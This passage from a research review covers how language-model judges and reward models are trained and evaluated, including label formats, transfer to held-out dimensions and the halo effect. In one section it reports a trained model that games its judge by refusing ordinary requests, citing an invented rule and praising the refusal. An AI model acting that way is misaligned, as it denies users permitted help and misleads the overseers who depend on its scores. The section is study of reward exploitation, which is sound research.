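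| Format | Prompts with a tie for the best answer | Effective number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 77–78% | 1.7–2.0 |
| 1 to 5 | 60–66% | 3.3–4.2 |
| 0 to 100 | 40–47% | 7.0–9.9 |

The effective number of levels is 1 divided by the probability that two random answers get the same score. It would be 101 if a judge used every value from 0 to 100 equally often. In practice, between 75% and nearly 100% of the scores were multiples of five. A 100-point scale therefore has only two to three times as many effective levels as a 5-point scale.

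Finer formats agreed better with reference scores from GPT-4. The top answer according to one judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was also a top answer by the reference scores 50.5% of the time with accept-or-reject verdicts, 58.2% with ratings from 1 to 5, and 60.7% with scores from 0 to 100. A common version of Kendall's correlation, $\tau_b$, obscures this pattern because its correction for ties favours coarse formats. By that measure, accept-or-reject was the best format for two of the three judges.

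The team then used DeepSeek's scores to select training data and fine-tuned 66 models, including some on randomly chosen data for comparison. Selected data generally produced better models than random data, but no format was detectably better than another, even though the formats chose mostly different answers. When the team kept answers to half of the prompts, the selections from two formats shared on average only 15% of their combined answers.

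Gondara and colleagues warn that this does not show the formats are equivalent. With 300 test prompts and three runs per condition, the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 3 to 5 percentage points in how often a model's answers beat the reference. Accept-or-reject did worse than the 5-point scale in all 12 comparisons and worse than the 100-point scale in 11 of 12, though the comparisons aren't independent because they share the same trained models and prompts. A small advantage for finer scores is therefore quite plausible. The judges also gave only their most likely score. Using expected scores instead, the team notes, would make even accept-or-reject verdicts nearly continuous and remove most ties without changing the labels.

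## Whether an evaluator carries over to dimensions it was not trained on

Developers often need scores for a dimension that nobody has labelled. A hospital might train an evaluator on the accuracy and organisation of health answers and later want to know whether the answers are complete. If the evaluator can score completeness from a written definition, the hospital needs no new annotation. Researchers test this on held-out dimensions, which they leave out of training.

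The dimension, the task or the domain can be new to an evaluator, and studies often mix these cases. In the hospital's case, only the dimension is new. The task is new if an evaluator trained on answers to questions has to score summaries. The domain is new if an evaluator trained on medical answers has to judge legal ones, or if, like the translation judge Remedy-R, it has to judge languages that were absent from its training data. Success in one of these cases is weak evidence of success in the others. An evaluator that detects clumsy prose may work equally well in medicine and law but still fail to recognise an incomplete answer.

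### Twelve rubrics or a thousand

In *Prometheus* (2023), Kim, Shin and colleagues trained Llama-2-Chat-13B to score a response from 1 to 5 on any dimension the user describes in a rubric, which defines the dimension and each score. GPT-4 expanded 50 handwritten rubrics into 1,000, then wrote 20 instructions for each rubric and responses meant to earn each of the five scores. It also wrote feedback on every response and a reference answer worth a 5.

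For comparison, the team trained the same model on 12 general rubrics, including factuality, readability and completeness. They call this baseline coarse, but each of its scores still belonged to a named dimension. The comparison therefore concerns how many dimensions an evaluator needs to see, and not whether overall labels are enough. These are the correlations with GPT-4's scores:

| Test | Before training | 12 rubrics | 1,000 rubrics |
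|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback Bench, rubrics from the set of 1,000 | 0.441 | 0.482 | 0.861 |
| Feedback Bench, new rubrics | 0.450 | 0.454 | 0.860 |
| Vicuna Bench, new rubrics | 0.211 | 0.307 | 0.466 |
| MT Bench, new rubrics | −0.020 | 0.417 | 0.473 |
| FLASK Eval, the 12 general rubrics | 0.265 | 0.517 | 0.467 |

Prometheus did as well on new rubrics as on familiar ones when the test data came from the same procedure as its training data. Its lead over a model trained on 12 rubrics was 0.41 on that data, but only 0.16 on Vicuna Bench and 0.06 on MT Bench, where several chatbots had written the responses. Much of the 0.41 lead probably came from training on answers that GPT-4 had made deliberately mediocre. The 12-rubric model did better on FLASK Eval, so a developer who already knows which dimensions matter may get better results by training on those.

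The two training sets differed in source and size as well as in the number of rubrics. The data for the 12 rubrics came from FLASK, an existing collection with responses from 15 models. Its scores were so skewed towards 5 that Kim and colleagues discarded more than half of the examples to balance them, which left 30,000 compared with 100,000 for Prometheus. They could not apply the general rubrics to their own data because GPT-4 had written each instruction for a specific rubric.

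Training on a few dimensions may even make an evaluator less accurate outside them. On a test of overall human preferences, the 12-rubric model was right 67.4% of the time, compared with 73.8% before training and 79.2% for Prometheus.

### Leaving dimensions out of training

Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) tested a new dimension on a familiar task more directly in *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B to judge related-work sections and peer-review comments. The review comments had scores from 1 to 5 for dimensions such as actionability (whether the comment tells the authors what to do), grounding (whether it refers to a specific part of the paper) and helpfulness. The prompt always defines the dimension, even a new one, and includes an example for each possible score.

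For one version, they removed all the actionability and grounding scores from training, about a third of the data, and then tested the evaluator on those two dimensions. Its rank among the other models puts its accuracy in these ranges:

| Evaluator | Actionability | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Trained without these two dimensions | 0.49–0.58 | 0.48–0.60 |
| Trained on all dimensions | 0.62 | 0.70 |
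| GPT-5.2, no training for this task | 0.40 | 0.66 |

Training on the other dimensions thus produced at least half of the possible improvement for actionability, and between a quarter and two thirds of it for grounding. This is good evidence that something carried over, but it's less clear what. The evaluator may have learned how this dataset uses a five-point scale. It may also have learned about actionability from the helpfulness scores, since a comment that tells authors what to do is usually helpful. Şahinuç and colleagues did not include a version trained on the 10,430 helpfulness scores alone, which would have come close to a comparison with coarse labels.

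Their evaluators carried over less well to new tasks. One task was to judge whether a revised paragraph followed an instruction and improved the text. Accuracy was 0.78, compared with 0.73 for the starting model and 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, which had no training for this purpose. The other task was to decide whether two summaries reach the same verdict on a paper's novelty. The best version scored 0.74, but 56 of the 76 pairs agreed, so answering "same" every time would also score 0.74. A version with only the first of two training stages scored 0.61, below the starting model's 0.71.

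The same comparison included a later 7B version of Prometheus. It scored 0.36 for actionability and 0.29 for grounding, so training to follow arbitrary rubrics did not carry over well to this specialised domain.

### New dimensions on new tasks

*UFEval* (Hong, Ying and colleagues, 2025) tested far more dimensions. Its dataset, FRABench, has 60,400 pairs of responses and 325,000 labels for 112 dimensions, covering text, answers about images, generated images, and outputs that mix text with images. GPT-4o supplied most of the labels. The team trained Qwen2-VL-7B on 18 kinds of task and tested it on ten others, using both dimensions from training, such as fluency, and 27 new ones.

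Every new dimension therefore appeared on a new task, which mixes the two kinds of novelty. Familiar dimensions on the same ten tasks provide a rough control. The figures show agreement with GPT-4o's labels, before and after training:

| Kind of output | Familiar dimensions | New dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 50.4% → 81.7% | 54.5% → 83.0% |
| Answers about images | 65.9% → 90.4% | 69.1% → 86.3% |
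| Generated images | 61.4% → 69.0% | 37.7% → 62.9% |
| Text mixed with images | 43.4% → 83.1% | 69.1% → 89.3% |

The trained evaluator, UFEval, was more accurate on new dimensions than on those it was trained on for two of the four kinds of output. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so UFEval may have learned GPT-4o's preferences. However, the results are similar with human labels for text (79.0% accuracy on familiar dimensions and 78.3% on new ones) and for generated images (62.1% and 66.1%). For the other two kinds of output, the paper reports the same human-label accuracy on familiar and new dimensions for every model, so those figures can't show whether accuracy changes on new dimensions.

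Hong and colleagues attribute the transfer to connections between dimensions, such as the close links among engagement, naturalness and creativity. These links make it less clear how new the new dimensions were, which the team checked by measuring how many words the definitions shared, as Kim and colleagues had done for Prometheus. But two definitions can share few words and still require nearly the same judgment. The study also has no evaluator trained on overall labels, so it doesn't show whether UFEval needed labels for separate dimensions to do this well.

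### When dimensions interfere

Training an evaluator on one dimension can also fail to help it on another, or make it worse. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* with UniEval, an evaluator built on the language model T5. To make training data, they damaged good summaries in a different way for each dimension. For coherence they replaced one sentence with a sentence from a similar summary, and for relevance they replaced several. For consistency they altered facts, such as names and numbers, and for fluency they repeated, deleted or shuffled words. UniEval learned to answer a yes-or-no question about each dimension, and its score is the probability of "yes".

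The team also trained evaluators on one dimension each and tested them on all four. The table shows rank correlations with human scores:

| Trained on | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.546 | 0.337 | 0.324 | 0.418 |
| Consistency | 0.176 | 0.472 | 0.366 | 0.176 |
| Fluency | 0.324 | 0.276 | 0.433 | 0.236 |
| Relevance | 0.543 | 0.324 | 0.340 | 0.463 |
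| All four together | 0.495 | 0.435 | 0.419 | 0.424 |
| All four, one after another | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 |

The relevance evaluator judged coherence almost as well as the coherence evaluator did, probably because the training data for both contained replaced sentences. The consistency evaluator was nearly useless for coherence. Transfer seems to have depended on how similar the faults in an evaluator's training data were to those it had to judge.

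An evaluator trained on all four dimensions together had a lower correlation on every dimension than evaluators trained on each one separately. The loss, which Zhong and colleagues call negative transfer, was largest for coherence. It depends partly on the training schedule. When the evaluator learned the dimensions one after another, with some earlier examples mixed in, its correlations for coherence and fluency rose above those of the separate evaluators, but its correlations for the other two did not.

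UniEval could also score a dimension it was not trained on. For the understandability of chatbot replies, its correlation with human scores was 0.468, compared with 0.327 for the best earlier evaluator. On a new task, judging sentences generated from data about restaurants and hotels, its correlation averaged 0.282. But the model had already reached 0.255 from training on general tasks, such as deciding whether one text follows from another, before it was trained on any of the four dimensions.

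Later work with larger models suggests that interference is less common but hasn't disappeared. Training UFEval on all four kinds of output, instead of only on answers about images, raised its accuracy on one benchmark of such answers from 60.1% to 68.6%. But on another benchmark, its accuracy at judging hallucinations fell from 62.8% before any of this training to 57.7% after it.

Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, looked for connections between dimensions in the weights of the models themselves. They trained three scalar reward models for Chinese legal texts from the same starting point. One judged style, another the legal elements (parties, facts, statutes and decisions), and the third the chain of reasoning. If $\theta_0$ is the starting model's weights and $\theta_d$ the weights after training on dimension $d$, the update is $\tau_d=\theta_d-\theta_0$. The similarity of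 two updates is

$$\cos(\tau_a,\tau_b)=\frac{\tau_a\cdot\tau_b}{\|\tau_a\|\,\|\tau_b\|},$$

which is 1 if they point in the same direction, −1 if they point in opposite directions and 0 if they are perpendicular. Across the weight matrices, its size averaged at most 0.03 and never exceeded 0.14.

A simplified case shows what this might mean. Suppose each update were a single small step down the gradient of that dimension's loss, so that $\tau_b=-\epsilon\nabla L_b$. Training on dimension $a$ would then change the loss on dimension $b$ by about

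$$\nabla L_b\cdot\tau_a=-\frac{1}{\epsilon}\,\tau_b\cdot\tau_a.$$

A positive similarity would mean that learning $a$ helps with $b$, a negative one that it hurts, and one near zero that it does neither. By this logic, learning about style should have almost no effect on how well an evaluator judges legal reasoning.

Because the similarity was low, Cai and colleagues added all three updates to the starting model to produce one evaluator for all three dimensions. This combined evaluator nearly matched the specialist on legal elements (65.8 compared with 66.3), but on style it scored 69.8%, compared with 81.8% for the specialist and 50% for guessing. On reasoning, each evaluator chose the best of five models' responses. The combined evaluator's choices scored 46.8 for quality, compared with 50.5 for the specialist's choices and an average of 45.4 across the five models. Updates that look independent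 can evidently still interfere with each other, perhaps because real training moves the weights too far for the single-step argument to hold.

The low similarity is also weak evidence about the dimensions, because the three models learned from different data. Comparing two models trained for the same dimension on different data would show how much similarity to expect when only the data differ. The team reports each specialist's results only on its own dimension, so the study doesn't directly test whether any of them could judge another dimension.

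### Writing criteria from preference labels

Coarse labels can also help define dimensions. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, often called Auto-Rubric, that leaves the judge's weights unchanged. For each pair of responses, a language model proposes criteria that explain why people preferred one of them. A judge then applies these criteria to the pair. If the judge picks the wrong response, the model revises the criteria, up to ten times.

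This produces many overlapping criteria, so the method keeps a varied subset. It represents each criterion as a vector, puts the vectors of a set $R$ into the columns of a matrix $E$, and looks for a set with a high coding rate:

$$C=\frac12\log\det\Big(I+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2|R|}E^\top E\Big).$$

Here $|R|$ is the number of criteria, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance, which the team set to 0.5. With natural logarithms, one criterion with a vector of length 1 has a rate of 0.80. Adding an exact copy leaves the rate at 0.80, while adding a criterion with a perpendicular vector raises it to 1.10. The method adds criteria one at a time and stops when they contribute too little.

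After 70 preference pairs, the method had about 60 criteria, which it grouped under five headings. These criteria raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, from 74.4% to 80.9%. An existing handwritten prompt reached 78.9% without any of the 70 labels, so the labels account for only part of the gain. A scalar model of the same size, trained on 26 million pairs, scored 78.2%. This comparison supports the view that coarse labels mostly elicit what a model already knows.

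Xie and colleagues tested Auto-Rubric on new domains but not new dimensions. Criteria from general conversation improved a larger judge's accuracy by 6.6 points on chat, 2.6 on mathematics and 2.1 on code. In each case the judge's task was to choose the better response overall. They did not check whether its scores for a single heading match people's scores for that dimension. Even Decomposed Reward Models, which also start from preferences, needed a few labelled examples to identify an attribute.

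### The halo effect as a rival explanation

Because of the halo effect, an evaluator can seem to transfer to a new dimension when it has not. Good answers tend to be good in most respects, so an evaluator that ignored the definition of completeness and repeated its overall impression would still produce scores that correlate with completeness. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness ratings nearly coincided, so an evaluator that only reproduced the helpfulness ratings would seem to judge correctness well even if it checked no facts.

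In an experiment with the 7B version of Prometheus, Kim and colleagues removed the rubric, which specifies the dimension to score. The evaluator's correlation on new rubrics fell only from 0.847 to 0.745. The reference answer may have contained some clues about the dimension, but most of the correlation evidently did not depend on the rubric.

Suppose people rate four answers about ibuprofen from 0 to 10, both overall and for completeness. Two evaluators, neither trained on completeness, then score it:

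| Answer | Overall, people | Completeness, people | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Q | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| R | 7 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| S | 7 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

Both evaluators have a correlation of exactly 0.8 with people's completeness ratings, but they differ on pairs of answers with equal overall quality. People found P more complete than Q, and R more complete than S. Evaluator 2 gets both comparisons right, while Evaluator 1 gets one right and one wrong, which is no better than guessing. Evaluator 1's correlation came entirely from giving higher scores to the two answers with better overall quality.

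With more data, a partial correlation does the same job:

$$r_{EC\cdot Q}=\frac{r_{EC}-r_{EQ}\,r_{CQ}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{EQ}^2)(1-r_{CQ}^2)}},$$

where $E$ is the evaluator's score, $C$ is people's completeness rating, $Q$ is their overall rating and each $r$ is an ordinary correlation. Evaluator 1 has a correlation of 0.894 with overall quality, and so does completeness. The numerator is therefore 0.8 − 0.894² = 0, and the partial correlation is 0. Evaluator 2 has a correlation of only 0.447 with overall quality, and its partial correlation is 1.

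Neither UFEval's results nor those for scientific writing include this control. Zhong and colleagues' table gives some evidence against a pure halo effect, because the consistency evaluator's scores correlated much more strongly with consistency than with coherence. Such a large gap would be surprising if the scores reflected only an overall impression. However, the relevance evaluator showed no such gap in favor of its own dimension.

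People show the halo effect too, which makes the control harder to apply. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in essay scoring by correlating what was left of the trait scores after a statistical model had accounted for differences between essays and raters. On one set of essays, the median correlation was 0.19 for language models, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters. On another, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. High correlations between raw trait scores are not evidence of a halo effect on their own, according to the paper, because strong writers tend to do well on every trait.

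If the human labels contain a halo effect, an evaluator can match them better by having one as well. Asking about each dimension separately may reduce the problem, which is why *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives judges one criterion at a time in its main runs.

### A test that could settle the question

The studies so far don't show whether an evaluator trained on coarse labels would handle new dimensions as well as one trained on fine-grained labels. To settle this, researchers could train two copies of the same model on the same answers, one with overall verdicts and the other with scores for several dimensions, and then test both on a dimension that neither was trained on.

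The two sets of labels should cost the same. At the speeds in Collins and colleagues' image study, the budget for judging an item on eight attributes would pay for three or four overall verdicts on it, which would make the coarse labels less noisy. Spending the money on new items might be better for the coarse evaluator, but the two copies would then no longer learn from the same answers, so a thorough experiment would try both.

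At test time, both evaluators should receive the same definition of the held-out dimension. People who supplied no training labels would score that dimension, and a separate group would rate overall quality, so that one person's general impression couldn't affect both ratings. The main result would be each evaluator's partial correlation with the held-out scores. The untrained model should be tested in the same way, because it may already be able to judge the new dimension. Repeating the experiment with different held-out dimensions would show whether the result depends on how closely they resemble the training dimensions.

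None of the studies above ran this test, though others may have. *SpeechCritic* (2026) collected suitable data by having people compare speech samples both overall and on five dimensions. Adding up the votes on the five dimensions with equal weights predicted the overall choice 93.0% of the time, and a more flexible formula did no better.

That could mean the five dimensions cover most of what listeners care about, or that listeners repeated their overall preference on each one. Withholding one dimension from training would help distinguish these explanations. If the dimensions are separate, an evaluator trained only on overall choices should have trouble predicting the withheld votes in pairs where they contradict the overall choice. If the votes mostly repeat the overall preference, there will be few such pairs, and the extra labels will have added little.

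## Whether correct verdicts come with sound reasons and make good training rewards

A generative judge can pick the better response and still give bad reasons for its choice. This matters most when its verdicts serve as rewards for another model.

### The credit problem

A comparison of two responses has only two possible verdicts, so a random guess is right half the time. A reward based only on whether the verdict matches the label gives a lucky guess as much credit as a sound analysis.

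Suppose a judge compares answers A and B about ibuprofen eight times, and the correct verdict is A. In two attempts it finds the false claim in B. In the other six it relies on something irrelevant, such as tone, and three of those happen to favour A. The table shows the advantage that GRPO gives each attempt under three rewards:

| Attempts | Verdict | Verdict-match reward | Extra point for sound reasons | Reward only if verdict and reasons are both right |
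|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sound analyses | A | +0.77 | +1.44 | +1.73 |
| Three lucky guesses | A | +0.77 | +0.16 | −0.58 |
| Three unlucky guesses | B | −1.29 | −1.12 | −0.58 |

With the verdict-match reward, three of the five attempts that training reinforces are guesses. In general, if a share $p$ of attempts are sound and the rest guess among $k$ equally likely answers, the share of right answers that are guesses is

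$$\frac{(1-p)/k}{p+(1-p)/k}.$$

With $p=0.25$, this is 60% for two possible answers but only 0.3% for a thousand. A correct final answer to a math problem is therefore much better evidence of sound reasoning than a correct verdict on a pair.

The verdict-match reward still favours sound analysis on average. In the example, the six guesses have an average advantage of −0.26, so guessing mainly adds noise. A cue that predicts the correct verdict better than chance does more harm. If the longer response is better in 80% of pairs, a judge that always picks the longer one gets an average reward of 0.8 per pair, and learning to find real errors can add at most 0.2.

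### How often right verdicts come with poor reasons

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges' critiques with those that annotators had written for HelpSteer3. The critique was flawed in 26% of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% from a 7B judge in the RM-R1 family. On mathematics problems, correct answers almost never came with invalid solutions.

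"Flawed" here means that the judge's critique had too little in common with the annotator's. If the judge found a real error that the annotator had missed, its critique would also count as flawed, so the true rates may be lower. The team checked the method on 49 critiques they had labelled by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the hand labels 92% of the time when it compared the main points of the two critiques, and 73% of the time when it assessed the judge's critique without seeing the annotator's.

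Judges with similar accuracy can also differ greatly in how well their reasons match those of human annotators. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 split annotators' explanations into three to seven separate points per pair. Each judge listed its five main reasons, and another model matched them one to one with the annotator's points. A judge's rationale consistency is the average share of the annotator's points that its reasons matched. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

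In one case, a user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters for a game called Tips. Both models picked the response that the annotator preferred. The explanation from o3 pointed out that the other response broke the limit and left out the game's name. The explanation from o3-mini cited emojis and a heading that described the advertisements as short as strengths, but didn't check their length. But even the best judges had a consistency of only about 0.4, so a low score partly reflects how many different reasonable points can be made about a pair of responses.

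Rationale consistency fell when the team trained a judge on verdicts alone. They then multiplied the verdict-match reward by a score that is higher when reasons matching the annotator's come early in the judge's list (last column of the first table). Consistency rose from 25% to 37%, and accuracy was 3 points higher on RM-Bench and 7 points higher on JudgeBench than with verdicts alone. The accuracy gains matter more than the rise in consistency, because a judge could learn to list the reasons annotators usually give without basing its verdict on them.

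### Spreading a few critiques over many verdicts

Most preference data contain no critiques. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained judges on 60,000 pairs, of which only 12,000 had a human critique. A helper model learns from these critiques to list the key points that a good analysis of a given pair should cover. A second helper checks the judge's analysis against the list and counts $m$ points as correctly covered, $u$ as missing and $e$ as misstated. The reward for a right verdict is $1+\lambda q$, where $\lambda$ is a weight and

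$$q=\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}.$$

An analysis that covers three of five points, omits one and misstates one gets $q=0.67$. Wrong verdicts earn nothing, however good the analysis.

The list is also used when every attempt at a pair is wrong, which would otherwise leave GRPO with no signal. The judge is given the points that one of its attempts missed or misstated, but not the correct verdict, and tries again. If the new attempt reaches the correct verdict, it replaces the old one.

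These are average accuracies over seven benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating the human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Verdict-match reward | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Verdict-match reward plus similarity to human critiques | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

EnGRICH beat the verdict-match reward by about three points. The fourth row shows the method of Wang, Wang and colleagues, which also extends the critiques to pairs that lack them, but condenses each comparison into a single number. It hardly differed from the verdict-match reward here, although its developers found a consistent improvement on HelpSteer3. Human critiques evidently don't always help, and imitating them made the smaller judge worse.

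Li and colleagues also trained the Gemma judge without parts of EnGRICH. When they rewarded reasons only on the 12,000 pairs with critiques, average accuracy was 67.4, the same as with verdicts alone. When they stopped training the model that lists key points after it had learned from the critiques, accuracy fell to 66.7. In the full method, that model also keeps learning from verdicts, because its reward is higher when its lists give higher scores to analyses that reached the right verdict. The whole gain over verdicts alone thus depended on combining a few detailed labels with many coarse ones.

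The reasons also improved. Without the reward for covering key points, 26% of the Gemma judge's correct verdicts had an unreliable critique, compared with 17% for the full method. The EnGRICH judge also worked better as a reward for training a chatbot than its counterpart trained on verdicts alone. The chatbot trained with the EnGRICH judge followed instructions correctly 87.1% of the time, compared with 83.7% with the other judge and 84.8% before training.

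Some of this may come from Qwen3.7-Max, a much larger model, which turned the human critiques into key points and labelled the examples for the checker. But accuracy rose with the number of human critiques while the pairs and verdicts stayed the same, so the critiques also contributed.

### Learning from a sentence of explanation

The self-distillation method of Hong and colleagues uses the one or two sentences in which annotators justify a preference. One model plays two roles. As the student, it judges a pair normally. As the teacher, it reads the student's judgment with the annotator's explanation $z$ in view. Training moves the student's prediction for each token towards the teacher's by minimising

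$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s_t,z)\big),$$

where $s_t$ is the text before token $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens. Unlike a verdict-match reward, this gives each token its own correction. Much of the correction falls where the judge chooses its criteria. The words that name a criterion made up 0.4% of tokens but 11.1% of the total loss.

The explanation sometimes makes the teacher more certain of the next word and sometimes less. If an explanation calls an answer hard to read, the teacher may become almost sure that the next criterion is "readability". Hong and colleagues suspect that such cases teach the student to memorise particular words. They therefore drop the 70% of positions where the explanation increases certainty most. These are the results for a 30B judge, with a variant of GRPO as the baseline that learns from verdicts alone:

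| Test | Verdicts only | Self-distillation | Self-distillation, 70% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (RM-Bench) | 74.1 | 76.7 | 80.5 |
| Factuality (RewardBench 2) | 71.8 | 78.5 | 79.2 |
| Staying on topic (RewardBench 2) | 80.0 | 86.3 | 85.7 |
| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | 95.6 | 94.5 | 95.6 |
| Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | 87.4 | 81.4 | 84.2 |
| Safety (RewardBench 2) | 92.4 | 87.3 | 88.4 |
| Average of both benchmarks | 80.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |

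Explanations helped when it was unclear which criterion should decide, but in mathematics, where correctness is the obvious criterion, verdicts alone did as well or better. The basic method had no overall advantage for this judge, so the average gain depended on dropping positions. Dropping a random 70% of positions gave 79.6, which shows that the choice of positions matters. But the team compared different percentages on the same two benchmarks, so the best percentage may look slightly better than it would on new data.

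They also used the judges to choose the best of eight pieces of creative writing. The pieces chosen by the full method's judge beat reference responses 63.2% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the judge trained on verdicts. They did not train a writing model with either judge, so this tests only selection.

### Rewarding each dimension

In *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a judge of generated and edited images writes its own dimensions and weights for each request, then scores both images from 0 to 4 on every dimension. During reinforcement learning, the dimensions are fixed and the reward compares the judge's scores with reference scores. Write $\Delta_i$ for the reference gap between the two images on dimension $i$, $\hat\Delta_i$ for the judge's gap, and $w_i$ for the weight. The reward is

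$$R=\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i\Big(1-\frac{|\hat\Delta_i-\Delta_i|}{8}\Big),$$

where $\phi_i$ is 1 if the judge and the reference favour the same image or both see a tie, 0.6 if only one of them sees a tie, and 0.1 if they favour opposite images.

In one example, the request was for an overhead shot of a writer creating stories. The judge correctly preferred the second image overall, but it also preferred the second image's depiction of the theme, while the reference favoured the first's. A reward based only on matching the overall verdict would have been 1. The dimension-level reward was 0.63, because the theme dimension contributed only 0.02 of a possible 0.30.

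Kan and colleagues report no version trained by reinforcement learning on verdicts alone, so it is unknown how this reward compares with one that only checks the verdict. Reinforcement learning added only 0.2 to 2.2 points to a judge that had already learned from written examples. They did test coarse labels in that earlier stage, where models trained to write an analysis by dimension beat models trained to output only the preferred image in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 1.2 to 5.1 points. The exception was a 4B judge of edited images, which scored 2.1 points higher on one benchmark when trained on the preference alone.

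The people who labelled these images supplied only preferences. Gemini 3.1 Pro was given those preferences and generated dimensions, weights and scores to fit them. The developers therefore got useful, detailed training targets without detailed human annotation.

### True or false against a score out of ten

Better judgments don't always make a better reward. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* tested this with untrained judges that checked answers to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria. For each criterion, the judge gave either a true-or-false verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and the reward was the weighted total. Two small language models, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, learned from these rewards, and a stronger model graded the results.

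The paper uses two measures of how well a reward separates answers. The tie rate is the share of pairs of answers to the same question that get equal rewards. The uniformity rate is the share of questions for which all eight sampled answers get the same reward. If six answers get 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs tie, but the group isn't uniform, so GRPO can still learn from it.

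True-or-false verdicts gave a tie rate of 26% to 38% and a uniformity rate of 3% to 8%. Scores out of ten lowered the tie rate in all eight settings and the uniformity rate in seven. Few groups were uniform even with true-or-false verdicts, because each reward combined several of them. A list of true-or-false verdicts on separate criteria is already a fine-grained judgment, so this experiment compares two levels of fine-grained judgment.

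Training with scores gave better results in 10 of 16 comparisons. That is weak evidence, since 16 coin flips would produce at least 10 heads 23% of the time. With the stronger judge, gpt-oss-20b, scores gave better results in seven of eight comparisons, and the average gain was 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a 3B judge, they did so in three of eight. Finer scores probably help only when the judge can use the extra levels sensibly.

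For gpt-oss-20b, scores usually trained better models than true-or-false verdicts did, but their measured judgment accuracy was lower in all four settings. The two accuracy figures are hard to compare, though, because the paper calculates them differently. A true-or-false verdict counts as correct if it matches the majority of three stronger models, while a score's accuracy drops by a tenth for every point it differs from their average.

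In 12 of 16 settings, models did best when the judge gave its verdict before explaining it. An explanation written after the verdict can't have influenced it, so any advantage over a verdict alone must come from the wording of the instructions or from chance. At least for these judges, writing out reasons before deciding did not reliably produce a better reward.

### How models exploit judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges and then used them to provide rewards. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the gold-standard judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges on the scores, from 0 to 9, that it gave to about 164,000 responses. Some of the smaller judges learned to output the score directly. Others first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, and were then trained with reinforcement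 learning. Each smaller judge then provided the rewards for training three language models, which the gold judge assessed as they trained.

Training with the direct-scoring judges failed in a familiar way. Most of the models eventually got nearly 9 out of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it. With the reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores kept rising, but the team read the outputs and found that the higher scores didn't mean the training had succeeded.

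One model, Llama-3.1-8B, learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule against answering, and then praise the refusal. The gold judge gave these outputs high scores, even after the team added a warning about the trick to the judge's instructions. On the creative part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with a different judge, the same model beat the baseline about 90% of the time. Models exploited both kinds of judge, but only the exploits learned from the reasoning judges also earned high scores from the gold judge.

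Agreement with the gold judge would not have predicted this difference. These are Krippendorff's alphas, multiplied by 100:

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | rise, then fall |
| 14B, score only, with criteria written by the gold judge | 89.7 | rise, then fall |
| 8B, reasons, but learned from scores alone | 86.0 | stay low or fall |
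| 4B, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | keep rising |
| 8B, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | keep rising |

The third and fifth rows come closest to a test of label detail. Both judges were the same size and wrote out their reasoning, but only one had seen the gold judge's reasoning during training. The added detail led the trained models to learn a more convincing exploit rather than better answers.

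Finer scales did not explain the pattern. In a smaller experiment, the gold judge chose the better of two responses instead of scoring each one, and the reasoning judge again started by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning. Gold scores still fell in training with the direct judge and rose in training with the reasoning judge, and the model trained with the reasoning judge again learned to manipulate judges.

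### Which of a judge's errors spread

It is not obvious which of a judge's errors on training questions will affect a model's answers to new ones. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this in 814 training runs. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5.

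Judges' errors about single answers mostly did not carry over to new questions. A judge accepted its own student's wrong answers more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions but only 3 points on new ones. Correct knowledge carried over just as poorly. Even a grader with the answer key corrected only about one extra answer in a hundred on new questions.

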